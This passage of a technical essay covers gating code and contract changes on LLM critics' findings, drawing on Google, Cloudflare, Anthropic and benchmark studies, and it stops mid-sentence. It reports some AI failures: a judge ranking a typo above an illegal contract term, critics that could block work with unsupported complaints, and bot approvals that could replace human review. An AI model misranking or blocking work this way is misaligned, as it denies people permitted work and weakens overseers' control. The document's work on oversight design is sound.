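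Failing to reproduce a fault doesn't always disprove it. The invoice code behaves the same way after every timeout, so one run is enough to show whether the fault is real. But a fault that depends on two jobs writing to the same record at the same moment might not appear in a hundred runs, so if it doesn't appear, the result should be "unresolved".

Some findings recur often enough to justify a permanent test. The engineer in Strategize Your Career found that an AI kept creating Java packages that broke the team's conventions, even though its instructions described those conventions. A rule in ArchUnit, a library for testing the structure of Java code, fixed the problem permanently. The team no longer needs a critic to find this fault or a second check to confirm it.

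### Turning a criticism into a statistical test

When a critic's claim is about data, a statistical test can replace a software test. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used such tests to check criticisms of statistical models. GPT-4 Turbo received a model's program and a description of the dataset, but not the data. For each possible flaw it identified, it wrote a short Python function *T* that reduces a dataset to one number. For radon levels in houses, *T* might be the difference in spread between basement readings and readings from the floor above.

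A program then calculated *T* for the real data *Y* and for *m* datasets $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ that it had simulated from the model:

$$p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[T(Y_i) \ge T(Y)\right].$$

This *p*-value is the share of simulated datasets with a value at least as high as the real one. If only 2 of 1,000 simulations reach the real value, *p* is 0.002, and the model probably fails to capture that property of the data.

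False alarms add up across tests, as they do with long rubrics. With 24 independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, a perfectly good model would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. Li and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests. With 24 tests, the original *p*-value has to be about 0.002 or lower to count as significant.

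The researchers tested the system on artificial data, where they knew whether each model was wrong. In one case, the data contained more extreme values than the model allowed for. The false positive rate, the share of correct models the system criticised, closely followed the chosen threshold. At every false positive rate, the system had a higher true positive rate, the share of wrong models it caught, than a standard check of the mean and variance. The paper plots these rates as curves and doesn't single out one pair.

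In another example, the researchers gave the system a radon model that left out which floor each reading came from. The test kept 5 of 20 criticisms. Four identified the missing variable, and the fifth was correct that the model's range of values was wrong but didn't include the reason. An LLM critic without the test gave generic advice, which led a second LLM to add irrelevant variables to the model.

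This design lets a team choose its false-alarm rate in advance, whereas with most critics the team can only measure it afterwards. But it requires a model that can simulate data, and there usually isn't one for a contract or a code change. Statistical significance also doesn't measure importance, since a large enough dataset will make a trivial discrepancy significant.

### Asking a second model whether the quotation supports the claim

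Many findings can't be checked by running code. If a critic quotes a contract clause and says that it breaks a limit on renewals, checking that claim requires reading the clause. A second model can do this, and its task is narrower than the critic's because it doesn't have to search the document for faults.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a genuine quotation fails to support the claim it is attached to. They asked 14 models 222 questions based on four clinical guidelines. They then gave a judge model only the question, one claim and the quotations attached to that claim.

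| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotations fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of the stronger models' claims that weren't fully supported were partly supported. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but didn't mention when to start. When the judge model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So the missing evidence was usually in those sections, but Opus 5 hadn't quoted enough of it.

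These results come from answers to medical questions rather than reports of faults, but they suggest limiting the claim field to a short statement of one fault, which should be easier to support. Among Opus 5's claims with a genuine quotation, the quotations fully supported 59.3% of those under 25 words and 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. Length doesn't explain the whole difference between models, however. Zhang and colleagues also found that most models improved when the prompt explicitly asked for quotations covering every point. If a quotation supports only part of a claim, the system can ask the critic for the missing evidence before discarding the finding.

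The judge in this study agreed closely with two human annotators, both authors of the paper, on a sample of 70 cases. Judges make more mistakes on harder material. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. This gave them 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. The page supported the claim in only 18.4% of the pairs. Eight models judged each pair.

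The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. F1 scores (the combined score with β = 1) for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.649 to 0.750. Leung and colleagues call the models statistically indistinguishable on this task because all the confidence intervals overlap. That is a little too strong, since all eight models judged the same pairs, so a direct comparison could detect smaller differences. The study also used only one report, with deliberately planted errors, and two of the eight models had helped produce the labels, which a person then reviewed.

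GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores (0.671 and 0.649) but erred in very different ways. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the supported claims, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47.0%. Their F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%. If a critic reported 40 real faults with adequate quotations, and the gate blocked only when a second model accepted the evidence, GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 7 of the 40 at these rates and GPT-OSS-120B about 19. Each real fault rejected this way can become an escape, and each bad finding that the checking model accepts can become a false block.

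*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared five verifiers on the same outputs. All five had been validated on labelled examples, yet their estimates of how many citations lacked support differed three- to sixfold. So a fall in the share of unsupported findings after a team changes its verifier may not mean the critic has improved. The study also found that a local model with 3 billion parameters separated supported from unsupported claims about as well as GPT-4o. For a question this narrow, setting the acceptance threshold on the team's own examples may matter more than using a larger model.

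The second model also needs the source itself. *CiteCheck* (2026) retrieves candidate sources and compares them with the citation field by field or in a similarly structured way. It beat the best directly prompted LLM by 5.8 points on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. HALLMARK gave the Qwen3 models only the reference. It seems wise to withhold the critic's severity label and general argument from the second model, as Zhang and colleagues' setup does in effect, so that it can't accept a persuasive explanation in place of the quotation.

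### Evidence that is present but not sufficient

Checking that every field contains something is much easier than checking that the contents prove the claim, and people can be tempted to treat the first check as the second. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measured this mistake in a related setting, the records that AI agents leave behind. For example, after an agent deletes a company's files, an investigator needs to know who acted, with whose authority and under which policy. A log of the agent's actions may exist without containing that information.

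The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases, one for each combination of eight kinds of record and eight conditions. In one condition, the record is complete. In the other seven, a program has removed or corrupted part of it, such as the applicable policy or the approval for the action. Solozobov counts an *overclaim* when a check classifies the evidence as sufficient even though a necessary part is missing or contradictory.

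| Check | Cases it called sufficient | Overclaims, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| An activity log exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A signed or tamper-evident entry exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| All four expected types of document exist | 8 | 0 |
| A validator for that kind of record passes | 8 | 0 |

Only eight cases were sufficient, so 48 of the 56 that passed the log check should have failed. All eight cases with a missing policy passed the three weakest checks.

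The perfect results in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single author wrote the rules that generated both the cases and the correct answers. The paper also warns that the results don't show how common such gaps are in practice. A check for four types of document could still pass a real record that lacks the one fact an investigator needs. The experiment does show that a record can keep a valid format and signature after losing the relevant content.

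For a gate, it follows that the team should specify what counts as sufficient evidence for each rule. Complete records are only a minimum.

| Rule | What a quotation can show | What else the gate should require |
|---|---|---|
| No hardcoded secrets | A password written in the code | The file does not contain test data |
| Never discard an error without recording it | An empty error handler | A run in which an error occurs and no log entry appears |
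| Only the owner can read an invoice | Often nothing, if the permission check is missing | A request from another user that succeeds |

The second row's requirement is needed because the quotation doesn't prove the fault by itself. `upload` might write to the log before it raises the error, in which case the empty handler discards nothing that the team needed. Each additional requirement reduces false blocks, but it also lets through real faults that the critic can't demonstrate.

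### Faults that leave nothing to quote

A critic cannot quote a permission check that is missing from the output. If the gate requires a quotation from the output, the critic must either leave the omission unreported or quote a nearby line that proves nothing. The record for an omission instead needs a quotation from the rule that requires the missing item, the place where the item should be, and the part of the output that the critic searched.

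The engineer in Strategize Your Career describes an AI reviewer's report that a program's messages lacked fields required by JSON-RPC, a standard format for calls between programs. The reviewer gave the location, named the missing fields and cited the section of the standard that requires them. The engineer, who didn't know the standard well, could confirm the finding with a quick read. In the system the article describes, several reviewers work independently, and another agent verifies and combines their findings before the engineer sees them. The article is one person's account and includes no measurements, so it can't show how many false findings the verification removes.

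A program can confirm that a message lacks a named field, but confirming the absence of something that could take many forms is harder. Searching the changed file for `check_permission` proves little if another file checks permissions before any request reaches that code. A more convincing behavioural test is to log in as a different user, ask for the invoice and see whether it comes back. A contract can't be run, so a reader or a second model has to read the whole document, including its annexes, and the record should list what they covered.

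Omissions can also be mislabeled in the reference set. In one of Wahi's cases, an agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction. The agent under test and the human reviewer both reported this, but the program that converted reviewers' comments into labels looked for a particular piece of text and, when it found none, marked the agreement as compliant. The agent's correct finding then counted as a false alarm. If a critic seems to invent many omissions, the team should read some of the original documents before making the evidence requirements stricter.

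### When a matching threshold rejects a correct extract

Some systems replace exact matching with a similarity score. Wahi's compliance tests compared the passage that an agent extracted with the passage that a human reviewer had marked. If *A* is the set of words in the extract and *B* the set of words in the reviewer's passage, the score is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together:

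$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

An extract passed if its score was at least 0.50. Agents failed this test when they left out standard opening phrases or replaced part of a long provision with an ellipsis, even though human readers considered their extracts correct.

Suppose a reviewer flags this sentence because the rules forbid raising prices without notice: "Notwithstanding any other provision of this agreement, the supplier may raise prices without notice." The sentence has 14 words, all different.

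| Extract | Score | Threshold of 0.50 | Exact match with the contract | Shows the violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "supplier may raise prices without notice" | 6/14 = 0.43 | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| "Notwithstanding any other provision of this agreement, the supplier may" | 10/14 = 0.71 | Passes | Passes | No |
| The whole sentence, but with "may not raise" | 14/15 = 0.93 | Passes | Fails | No, it reverses the meaning |

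The threshold rejects the only useful extract and accepts the other two. Adding an unimportant word, "the", to the front of the useful extract would change the result by raising its score to exactly 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would let the useful extract pass, but the two bad ones would still pass too.

The score measures how similar two passages are in length and vocabulary, but the program should check whether the words a critic quotes occur together in the document, in that order. This check handles the first and third extracts correctly. The second is a genuine quotation that proves nothing. String matching can't detect that, so the quotation then needs a check based on meaning.

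## Choosing which findings may block

A finding can pass every evidence check and still be too minor to hold up a contract. For example, a critic can quote a stray semicolon exactly, give its location and name the punctuation rule it breaks.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how hundreds of Google engineers spent a week in May 2009 reviewing warnings from FindBugs, a tool that searches Java programs for patterns that often indicate bugs. Of the 3,954 warnings they reviewed, they filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings pointed to actual bugs that weren't important enough to fix. A gate that blocked on every real bug would have stopped work over bugs that the engineers chose not to fix.

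### Four criteria for a blocking category

A category of finding is a good candidate for blocking if it meets four criteria. First, the problem does serious harm. If a password gets into a shared repository, someone has to replace it everywhere, whereas a poor variable name can be fixed later. Second, people can state what the category includes and excludes, as they can for "discards an error without recording it" but not for "inadequate error handling". Third, the finding comes with evidence that something other than the critic can check. Fourth, the critic's measured precision for that category is high enough given the disruption a false block causes.

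The table applies the first three to the invoice example. Only measurement can settle the fourth.

| Category | Serious harm? | Clear boundary? | Checkable evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded secret | Yes | Yes, once the rule exempts test data | Quotation and file path | Candidate |
| Error discarded without a record | Often | Yes | A run in which the upload fails and no log entry appears | Candidate |
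| Missing permission check | Yes | Yes, if the team has written down who may see what | Another user's request succeeds | Candidate where such a test can run |
| Inadequate error handling | Sometimes | No | None until the critic names an input that fails | Advisory |
| Unclear variable name | No | No | Quotation | Advisory |

The precision a category needs depends on what blocking adds to advice. Let *p* be the share of the category's findings that are real, *H* the harm a real fault does if it gets merged, *q* the share of real faults that developers would fix anyway after an advisory finding, and *B* the cost of a false block. If a block always gets a real fault fixed, blocking beats advising when

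$$p(1-q)H > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{B + (1-q)H}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false block wastes 2 hours, a merged fault wastes 20, and developers fix 70% of the real faults reported to them without a block. Blocking then saves time only if precision exceeds 25%. If developers already fix 95%, blocking prevents fewer merged faults, so the threshold rises to 67%.

For very harmful faults, the formula gives thresholds that are too low to use. If a merged fault causes 200 hours of extra work and developers fix 70%, any precision above about 3% would justify blocking, but then up to 97 of every 100 blocks would be false. People would learn to override the gate without reading the finding, so it would soon stop no faults. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats *B* as constant, when each false block makes people take the next one less seriously. The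 threshold it gives is best treated as a minimum.

### How Google ties a check's power to its error rate

Google has long set much stricter limits for static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The limits apply to *effective false positives*, findings that lead to no positive action from the developer. These include correct warnings that developers misunderstand, but not mistaken warnings that lead someone to make the code clearer.

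| Where the finding appears | What it can stop | Effective false positives | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | The build | None | Concerns correctness, not style; easy to understand and fix |
| Check before a commit, which a team chooses to add | The commit | Usually none | Often specific to the team's own library or language |
| Comment in code review | Nothing directly | Under 10% | Could significantly affect code quality |

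Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues admit that the first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but say it seems to suit developers and matches the limit at other companies. Code review comments also have more force than they appear to in the table, since reviewers typically withhold approval until the code's author has addressed them.

Before Google makes a check a compiler error, it fixes every existing instance of the problem in its codebase so that the new rule doesn't block unrelated work. A team that lets a critic block changes over problems in old code as well as new code would need to do the same.

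New checks for code review have to earn their place. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder* (2015), describe how Google runs a new check on existing code and has people verify a statistically sound sample of the results. The check's author can also try it on volunteers first. After launch, Google tracks

$$\text{not-useful rate} = \frac{N}{N + F + A},$$

where *N* is the number of clicks on "Not useful", *F* the number of times a reviewer clicks "Please fix", and *A* the number of times an author applies the suggested fix. A rate of 10% or more puts the check on probation, and above 25% Google may switch it off. One checker for documentation comments had worked its way below 10% when a bug in week 24 of 2014 sharply raised its rate. The fix came out in week 33. A good record can therefore go bad quickly, and a team needs a rule for demotion as well as promotion.

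Clicks are an imperfect measure. Many authors fix a problem before a reviewer can click "Please fix", which makes the "Not useful" rate too high. Others ignore findings instead of clicking "Not useful", which makes it too low. Neither clicks nor effective false positives would work well for a category that already blocks, because a blocked developer has to do something. If someone rewrites good code to get past the gate, the false block would look like a success. Once a category can block, people have to read a sample of the blocked outputs and judge whether the findings were right.

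### Starting every category as advisory

An LLM critic's findings can be allowed to block in the same way, one category at a time. Each category starts as advisory, and the gate records which outputs it would have stopped. People who did not write the outputs then check those findings. By the 3/*n* rule, about 30 findings in a row without a mistake would show that no more than roughly 10% of the category's findings are false. With one mistake, the team would need 46 findings for the same assurance. A category that produces two findings a month would take more than a year to reach 30, so it makes sense to run the critic over old changes too, as Google does with its checks.

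A static check behaves the same way until someone edits it, but a critic's record applies only to the model, prompt and tools it was measured with. If any of these changes, the critic's categories of findings should go back to advisory until a new sample confirms their precision.

The main drawback of this approach is that developers may ignore advisory findings. According to a chapter on static analysis by Google, developers there repeatedly ignored compiler warnings, so the company now either makes a compiler check an error or leaves it out of the output. If developers ignore a critic's advisory findings too, real faults will get through during the trial, and the team will learn little about precision from their reactions. The team therefore has to assign people to check the findings and set a date for deciding whether to let the category block. Meanwhile, it can still use other tools to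 guard against the most dangerous faults. For example, an ordinary secret scanner can block known password formats from the first day, while the critic's findings on less obvious secrets remain advisory.

### Cloudflare's code reviewer

The critic that Cloudflare built for its own engineers blocks mainly on severity, not on a list of categories. When someone opens a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), up to seven specialised reviewers examine it, each a model with its own prompt. They label every finding as one of the following:

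- critical: it will cause an outage or is exploitable
- warning: it is a measurable regression or a concrete risk
- suggestion: it is an improvement worth considering

The prompts also list what to leave out. The security reviewer looks for hardcoded secrets, injection attacks, ways around authentication and similar faults. It should not report theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions or problems in old code the change doesn't affect. It also should not suggest a different library, or extra layers of defence where the main one is adequate. Cloudflare says these exclusions are a big reason the system averages only about 1.2 findings per review, but it reports no comparison with a version that lacks them.

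A coordinating model then merges duplicates and drops findings that it considers speculative, trivial or wrong. If it is unsure, it can read the source code. It reaches one of these decisions:

| Findings | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | Approves the merge request |
| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | Approves it |
| Some warnings, no risk to production | Approved with comments | Approves it |
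| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | Withdraws the system's earlier approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Significant concerns | Blocks the merge |

Cloudflare deliberately favours approval, so a single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change whatever the models found. This lets engineers ship an urgent fix, and it prevents a fault in the AI reviewer or an outage at a model provider from blocking them.

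This system's security reviewer is supposed to report hardcoded secrets, such as the plain-text password in `export.py`, but it doesn't have to label them critical. If the model judges that outsiders could not exploit the password, it may label the finding a warning, and the change could go through.

### What code decides and what the models decide

Code controls what gets reviewed and by how many reviewers. It removes lock files, minified files and most generated files from the changes before the models see them, but keeps database migrations. Changes of up to 10 lines in at most 20 files get the coordinator and one general reviewer. Changes of up to 100 lines get more reviewers, and larger changes get the full set, as does any change to files with security-related paths. Under these rules, a one-line change that added a password to `export.py` might never reach the security reviewer. Cloudflare's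 system looks for the "break glass" comment before the review starts, which suggests that code handles the override too.

Models make most of the remaining decisions, including finding faults, assigning severity and discarding findings. Cloudflare calls the decision table a "strict rubric" and says the coordinator makes the final judgement call. A program could apply the rule about critical findings by counting them, but it could not decide whether several warnings "suggest a risk pattern". Even the count would depend on the severity labels one model assigned and on which findings another model had removed. The table is therefore mostly a rubric, with the weaknesses of any written instruction to a model.

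### Reading the first month's figures

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests and produced 159,103 findings. Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proudest of the 0.6% figure, but it doesn't measure how often the system wrongly blocked a merge request.

Calculating a false-block rate would require knowing how many merge requests the system blocked, which Cloudflare does not report, and whether each block was right. The 288 overrides could come from a system that blocked 300 merge requests and was nearly always wrong, or from one that blocked 5,000 and was rarely wrong. Some overrides may not have been responses to false blocks, because an engineer with an urgent fix can use "break glass" before the review begins. Developers can also deal with a false finding in ways that the 288 does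 not include. If they reply "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the model treats the finding as resolved. If they disagree, the coordinator evaluates their argument and either withdraws the finding or replies with a counterargument. They can also change good code to clear the finding.

Overrides would be more informative if each one applied to a single finding. In GitHub's quality gate, for example, someone has to fix or dismiss every finding at or above the chosen severity before the merge can go ahead. A team could then check a sample of the dismissed findings in each category.

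Cloudflare also gives no figures for escapes. To estimate them, it would have to trace later incidents back to changes the system had approved, or have people review a sample of approved changes.

The breakdown by reviewer raises further questions.

| Reviewer | Critical findings | All findings | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 155 | 26,432 | 0.6% |
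| Performance | 65 | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| Security | 484 | 11,985 | 4.0% |
| Company standards | 224 | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| Instructions for AI agents | 18 | 6,878 | 0.3% |
| Release | 19 | 745 | 2.6% |

These rows add up to 145,207 findings, which is 13,896 short of the stated total, and Cloudflare does not explain the gap. The missing findings may come from the general reviewer for small changes, which has no row of its own. It would have had to produce a little over one finding for every two of the 24,529 smallest reviews, which is plausible.

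In Cloudflare's table, the share of findings rated critical is more than twice as high for the code-quality reviewer as for the security reviewer, although Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer has the highest share, at 4%. The code-quality reviewer produced 87% of all the critical findings in the table, so a broad category with no obvious boundary probably accounts for most of the blocks. If Cloudflare wanted to look for false blocks, it should start with that category. The counts may include the same fault several times, because the system reviewed each merge request 2.7 times on average and has to repeat any unfixed finding.

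### Written standards that earn the power to block

Cloudflare's later programme for engineering standards comes closer to a fixed list. In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann describes more than 60 documents, each covering one area of engineering. Any interested employee with the relevant competence can propose a document, and the person responsible for that area gives final approval. Each rule in these documents contains the word MUST or SHOULD. An agent extracts the rules into a data file and gives each one a permanent identifier.

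Once a document is "approved", the code reviewer can report violations, but only as advice. Someone has to separately promote the document to "enforced" before its MUST rules can block anything, and its other rules never can. In Reimann's example, a document on internal services says that teams MUST describe their programming interfaces in a standard format. The document is only approved, so a team that breaks this rule gets a recommendation.

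The separate step gives teams time to adapt and Cloudflare time to solve problems with enforcement. Reimann does not mention a minimum precision that a rule must reach before it is enforced, which is the main difference from Google's practice. Cloudflare could easily add such a requirement, because the permanent identifiers already let it follow a rule across its systems. But it would have to reset a rule's record whenever its wording changed, since the identifier stays the same.

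For enforced rules, a model still judges how severe a violation is, and that determines whether the reviewer withholds its approval or blocks the merge.

The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations, and almost 16,000 of them, about 7%, caused it to withhold approval. Reimann's introduction and a Cloudflare post both describe this as 16,000 blocked *merges*. The number of blocked merges may be different, because one merge request can break several rules and a withheld approval doesn't always block a merge. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards Into an AI-Enforced Control System* (August 2026) uses the more careful wording. None of these accounts reports how many of the 16,000 findings were wrong.

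The volume is also hard to compare with the earlier figures. Reimann's total covers about four months, or roughly 57,500 violations a month, six times what the standards reviewer produced in the month to 9 April. Cloudflare may have added rules and repositories, or the two totals may count repeated findings differently.

Some rules no longer need a critic. Cloudflare has turned mechanical rules for TypeScript into settings for a linter, a program that checks code against fixed patterns. The linter responds in milliseconds, while the AI reviewer takes a couple of minutes. When a category of findings can be defined that precisely, checking for it with ordinary code is better than letting the critic block on it.

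### Leaving the decision to a code owner

Anthropic takes a different approach in its guidance for teams that use AI review. Findings don't approve or block a pull request on their own, and a code owner, someone responsible for that part of the code, has to approve it. Requiring a minimum number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the total. Anthropic therefore tells teams to give every file a human owner and keep the owners' credentials away from AI agents. Approvals should also lapse when someone adds new commits.

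Under this policy, a mistaken finding can't stop a change unless a person believes it. The owner can also act on a serious fault that no list anticipated. But the policy works only if owners read the findings and have time to think about them, which is doubtful given the falling rates of human review at many companies. An owner might approve everything, so that the findings have no effect, or reject every change with an "Important" finding, so that the model's severity label becomes an automatic block. Anthropic recommends comparing the defects that teams catch before merging with those that reach production, but gives no results.

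A mixed policy seems reasonable for most teams. A few categories of findings with good track records can block automatically, and a code owner decides on the rest.

### When the critic ranks faults in the wrong order

Severity labels are convenient because they cover faults that nobody foresaw, but they let a model decide whether a finding is advice or a block. In Cloudflare's table, warnings outnumber critical findings by almost eight to one. If the models had labelled 5% of those warnings as critical, there would have been 39% more critical findings.

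The contract case that Wahi reports shows how badly a model can rank faults. The judge failed an agent that had caught the illegal 36-month term, because the agent had not reported a stray semicolon in a fragment about the notice period. A human expert concluded that the judge had ranked a typo above a three-year commitment. Wahi calls this *severity misordering*. The suggested remedy is to write the order of severity into the rubric, but Wahi lists the problem as still open.

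With a list of blocking categories, the model's ranking matters much less. The list would include "initial term above the limit" but not "punctuation", so if the critic labels the semicolon as critical, the label has no effect. For the initial term, the critic extracts the number of months, 36, and a program compares it with the limit.

The model still has to choose a category for each finding, and it could make the same mistake there. A critic might report the semicolon in the notice period as a "defective notice clause", which could well be on the list. It helps to require specific evidence for each category, such as two different notice periods the clause could mean because of the semicolon. Before allowing a category to block, the team can also put the same minor fault in ten slightly different texts and count how often the critic assigns it to a blocking category.

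The reference cases need the same scrutiny. Another of Wahi's contract tests mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, so a critic that ranked faults sensibly would have failed it.

Google went further and removed severity ratings from its review-time checks, along with the personal filters that let developers hide results they disliked. While developers could hide results, faults in the checks went unreported. For example, a C++ style checker was also running on Objective-C files, and the developers who worked on those files had hidden its output. After the ratings and filters were removed, people complained, and Google fixed or disabled the bad checks. A critic's gate may likewise need only two categories of findings, blocking and advisory. A finer ranking can help people decide what to read first, without affecting the outcome.

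### Serious faults outside the list

A fixed list of blocking categories fails when a critic finds a serious fault that fits none of them. Suppose the invoice job sends each customer's invoice to the next customer. The critic finds the fault, quotes the code and demonstrates the problem, but the gate lets the change through because the team's list has no category for sending data to the wrong person.

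One response is to add a catch-all category such as Cloudflare's "production safety risk". That would probably let fewer faults through, but the model would again decide what may block, and people would have no clear definition to check its findings against. The category's measured precision would also mean little, because it would cover different kinds of fault from month to month.

A safer option is to send unlisted findings that the critic rates critical to a named person, who can stop the change. The critic still cannot block anything alone, but the change can't go through until that person has read the finding. This delays some good changes, so the team has to count the delays along with its false blocks. It also has to limit how many findings it sends, or the person will start approving changes without reading the findings.

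The team can then use the person's decisions to find categories missing from the list. Similarly, a Google developer who discovers a bug can write a check to prevent the same kind of bug elsewhere. In the invoice example, the team could add "sends one customer's data to another" as an advisory category after the first such finding, run the critic on old changes, and promote the category if its record is good. The list will always lag somewhat behind the faults that occur, and a critic that overlooks a new kind of fault won't help the team add it.

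## Computing the verdict in code

Once a team has decided which categories of findings may block a change, a short program can turn the critic's checked findings into a verdict. The rule in the invoice example either blocked a change or let it through. A working gate also needs to return "undetermined" when a review fails or a check can't finish.

```python
def decide(review, may_block):
    listed = [f for f in review.findings if f.category in may_block]
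    if any(f.check == "confirmed" for f in listed):
        return "block"
    if not review.usable or any(f.check == "unresolved" for f in listed):
        return "undetermined"
    return "pass"
```

By the time this code runs, each finding has a category and a check result. "Confirmed" means the evidence passed its checks, "rejected" means it failed them or was missing, and "unresolved" means a check could not finish, for instance because a test server was down. `review.usable` is true only if the critic finished, a program could read its answer, and the team has defined every category the critic used. Without that last condition, a blocking finding would become advisory if the critic wrote "hard-coded secret" instead of "hardcoded secret".

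| Finding | Category on the list? | Check result | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in `export.py`, line 14 | Yes | Confirmed | Block |
| Error handling "may be insufficient" | No | Rejected, no evidence | None |
| Unclear name `tmp2` | No | Confirmed | None |

After the agent removes the password, neither remaining finding is in a listed category, so the function returns "pass". If the critic had timed out on the second submission, the function would have returned "undetermined".

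The order of the lines matters when the check confirms the password but a test for another listed fault can't run. The function blocks the change, because no result from that test could clear it. A complaint without evidence must count as rejected. If it counted as unresolved, the critic could hold up any change by filing a vague complaint under a listed category.

The code doesn't use the critic's overall verdict, so a critic that answers "block" but lists no findings can't stop a change. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, by contrast uses the judge's verdict when there are no findings, so a "fail" with no findings stands. Otherwise, its code changes the verdict to "fail" if any finding fails and to "pass" if all of them pass. That may suit a benchmark, but a developer blocked without any findings would have nothing to fix. A merge gate could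 treat such a review as unusable and return "undetermined".

### Who can overrule whom

PROCTOR, Wahi's system for improving prompts automatically, combines fixed checks with a model's assessment. A model called the Optimizer drafts an edit *p* to the current prompt *S*. The edit then goes through three stages.

| Stage | What it examines | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks, *M* | Number of changes and new examples, instructions to use files or tools, whether the prompt still parses and keeps its output format | Almost nothing |
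| A model reviewer called the Teacher, *T* | Whether the edit generalises, fits the prompt's structure, is concise and can be carried out | About 10,000 tokens |
| Re-evaluation, *R* | The pass rate on the training cases | Tens of millions of tokens |

The system follows two rules:

$$\text{apply } p \iff M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1, \qquad \text{keep } p \iff R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S),$$

where $S \oplus p$ is the edited prompt. After a rejection, the Optimizer receives the reason and has up to three attempts to revise the edit. The mechanical checks come first, so the Teacher never spends tokens on an edit that they have already rejected.

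The Teacher can veto an edit that passes the mechanical checks, but it can't overturn a mechanical rejection. If it could, *M* would have no effect in the first rule, because the Teacher's answer would decide every case. The mechanical checks also test facts that a model's opinion can't change, such as whether a prompt parses. Passing them only means that the edit has none of the problems on a short list, so the Teacher keeps its veto.

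*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) applies a similar separation to fact-checking. Three judges propose a verdict on a claim. If a separate model finds mixed evidence for part of the claim, code vetoes a "supported" or "refuted" verdict and changes it to "conflicting". The code then withholds any remaining "supported" or "refuted" verdict if the judges' average confidence is below a threshold. At a given threshold, adding the veto can't increase the number of claims declared supported or refuted, but it may remove correct verdicts. Xu measured only a modest gain over the threshold alone, with an interval that included zero.

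PROCTOR's third stage is necessary because the Teacher reads an edit without seeing its effect. Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals over about 50 rounds. In six of these, the edit passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review but then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The pass rate has weaknesses too. In the contract suites with free-form answers, a language model decides whether each case passes, so a model still influences the final stage. Wahi also reports that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case, which is 5.9 percentage points in the several suites with 17 cases. Because of this random variation, a rule with no tolerance can undo a harmless edit or keep a slightly harmful one.

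A wrong mechanical check is harmful because no model can correct it. In PROCTOR, the shared instructions let the Optimizer make up to four changes and add three examples per turn, but the mechanical checks normally rejected anything above two changes or one example. An Optimizer that followed its instructions could therefore exceed a limit missing from them. This caused two of the 13 logged events, each of which required only a retry. In a merge gate, the same mismatch would wrongly block every similar change until a person fixed the check.

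These losses add up because a good edit must pass every check. If each of four mechanical checks wrongly rejected 2% of good edits, the Teacher wrongly rejected 10%, and the errors were independent, the system would lose 17% of good edits. A team should therefore have people read a sample of the mechanical rejections as well as the approvals.

People, rather than a model, should decide which rules belong in *M*. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether models can tell which rules a fixed procedure can check, using rules that included requirements from regulatory text, and concluded that they can't do so reliably. Requiring several models to agree that a rule was checkable was not enough of a safeguard. People should also test each proposed check on outputs with known answers.

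### When criteria conflict

The gate described so far blocks on a single confirmed finding. Other decisions, such as choosing between two candidate answers, require weighing several criteria. Pan and colleagues found that models often pick a winner when the rubric doesn't support one, and they propose doing the weighing in code.

For each criterion, the program records +1 if only answer A passes, −1 if only answer B passes, and 0 if they do equally well. These numbers form a list *x*. The team specifies a set *W* of permitted weightings, each of which adds up to 1. For a weighting *w*, the sum $w^\top x$ is A's lead over B. The *identified-first rule* is

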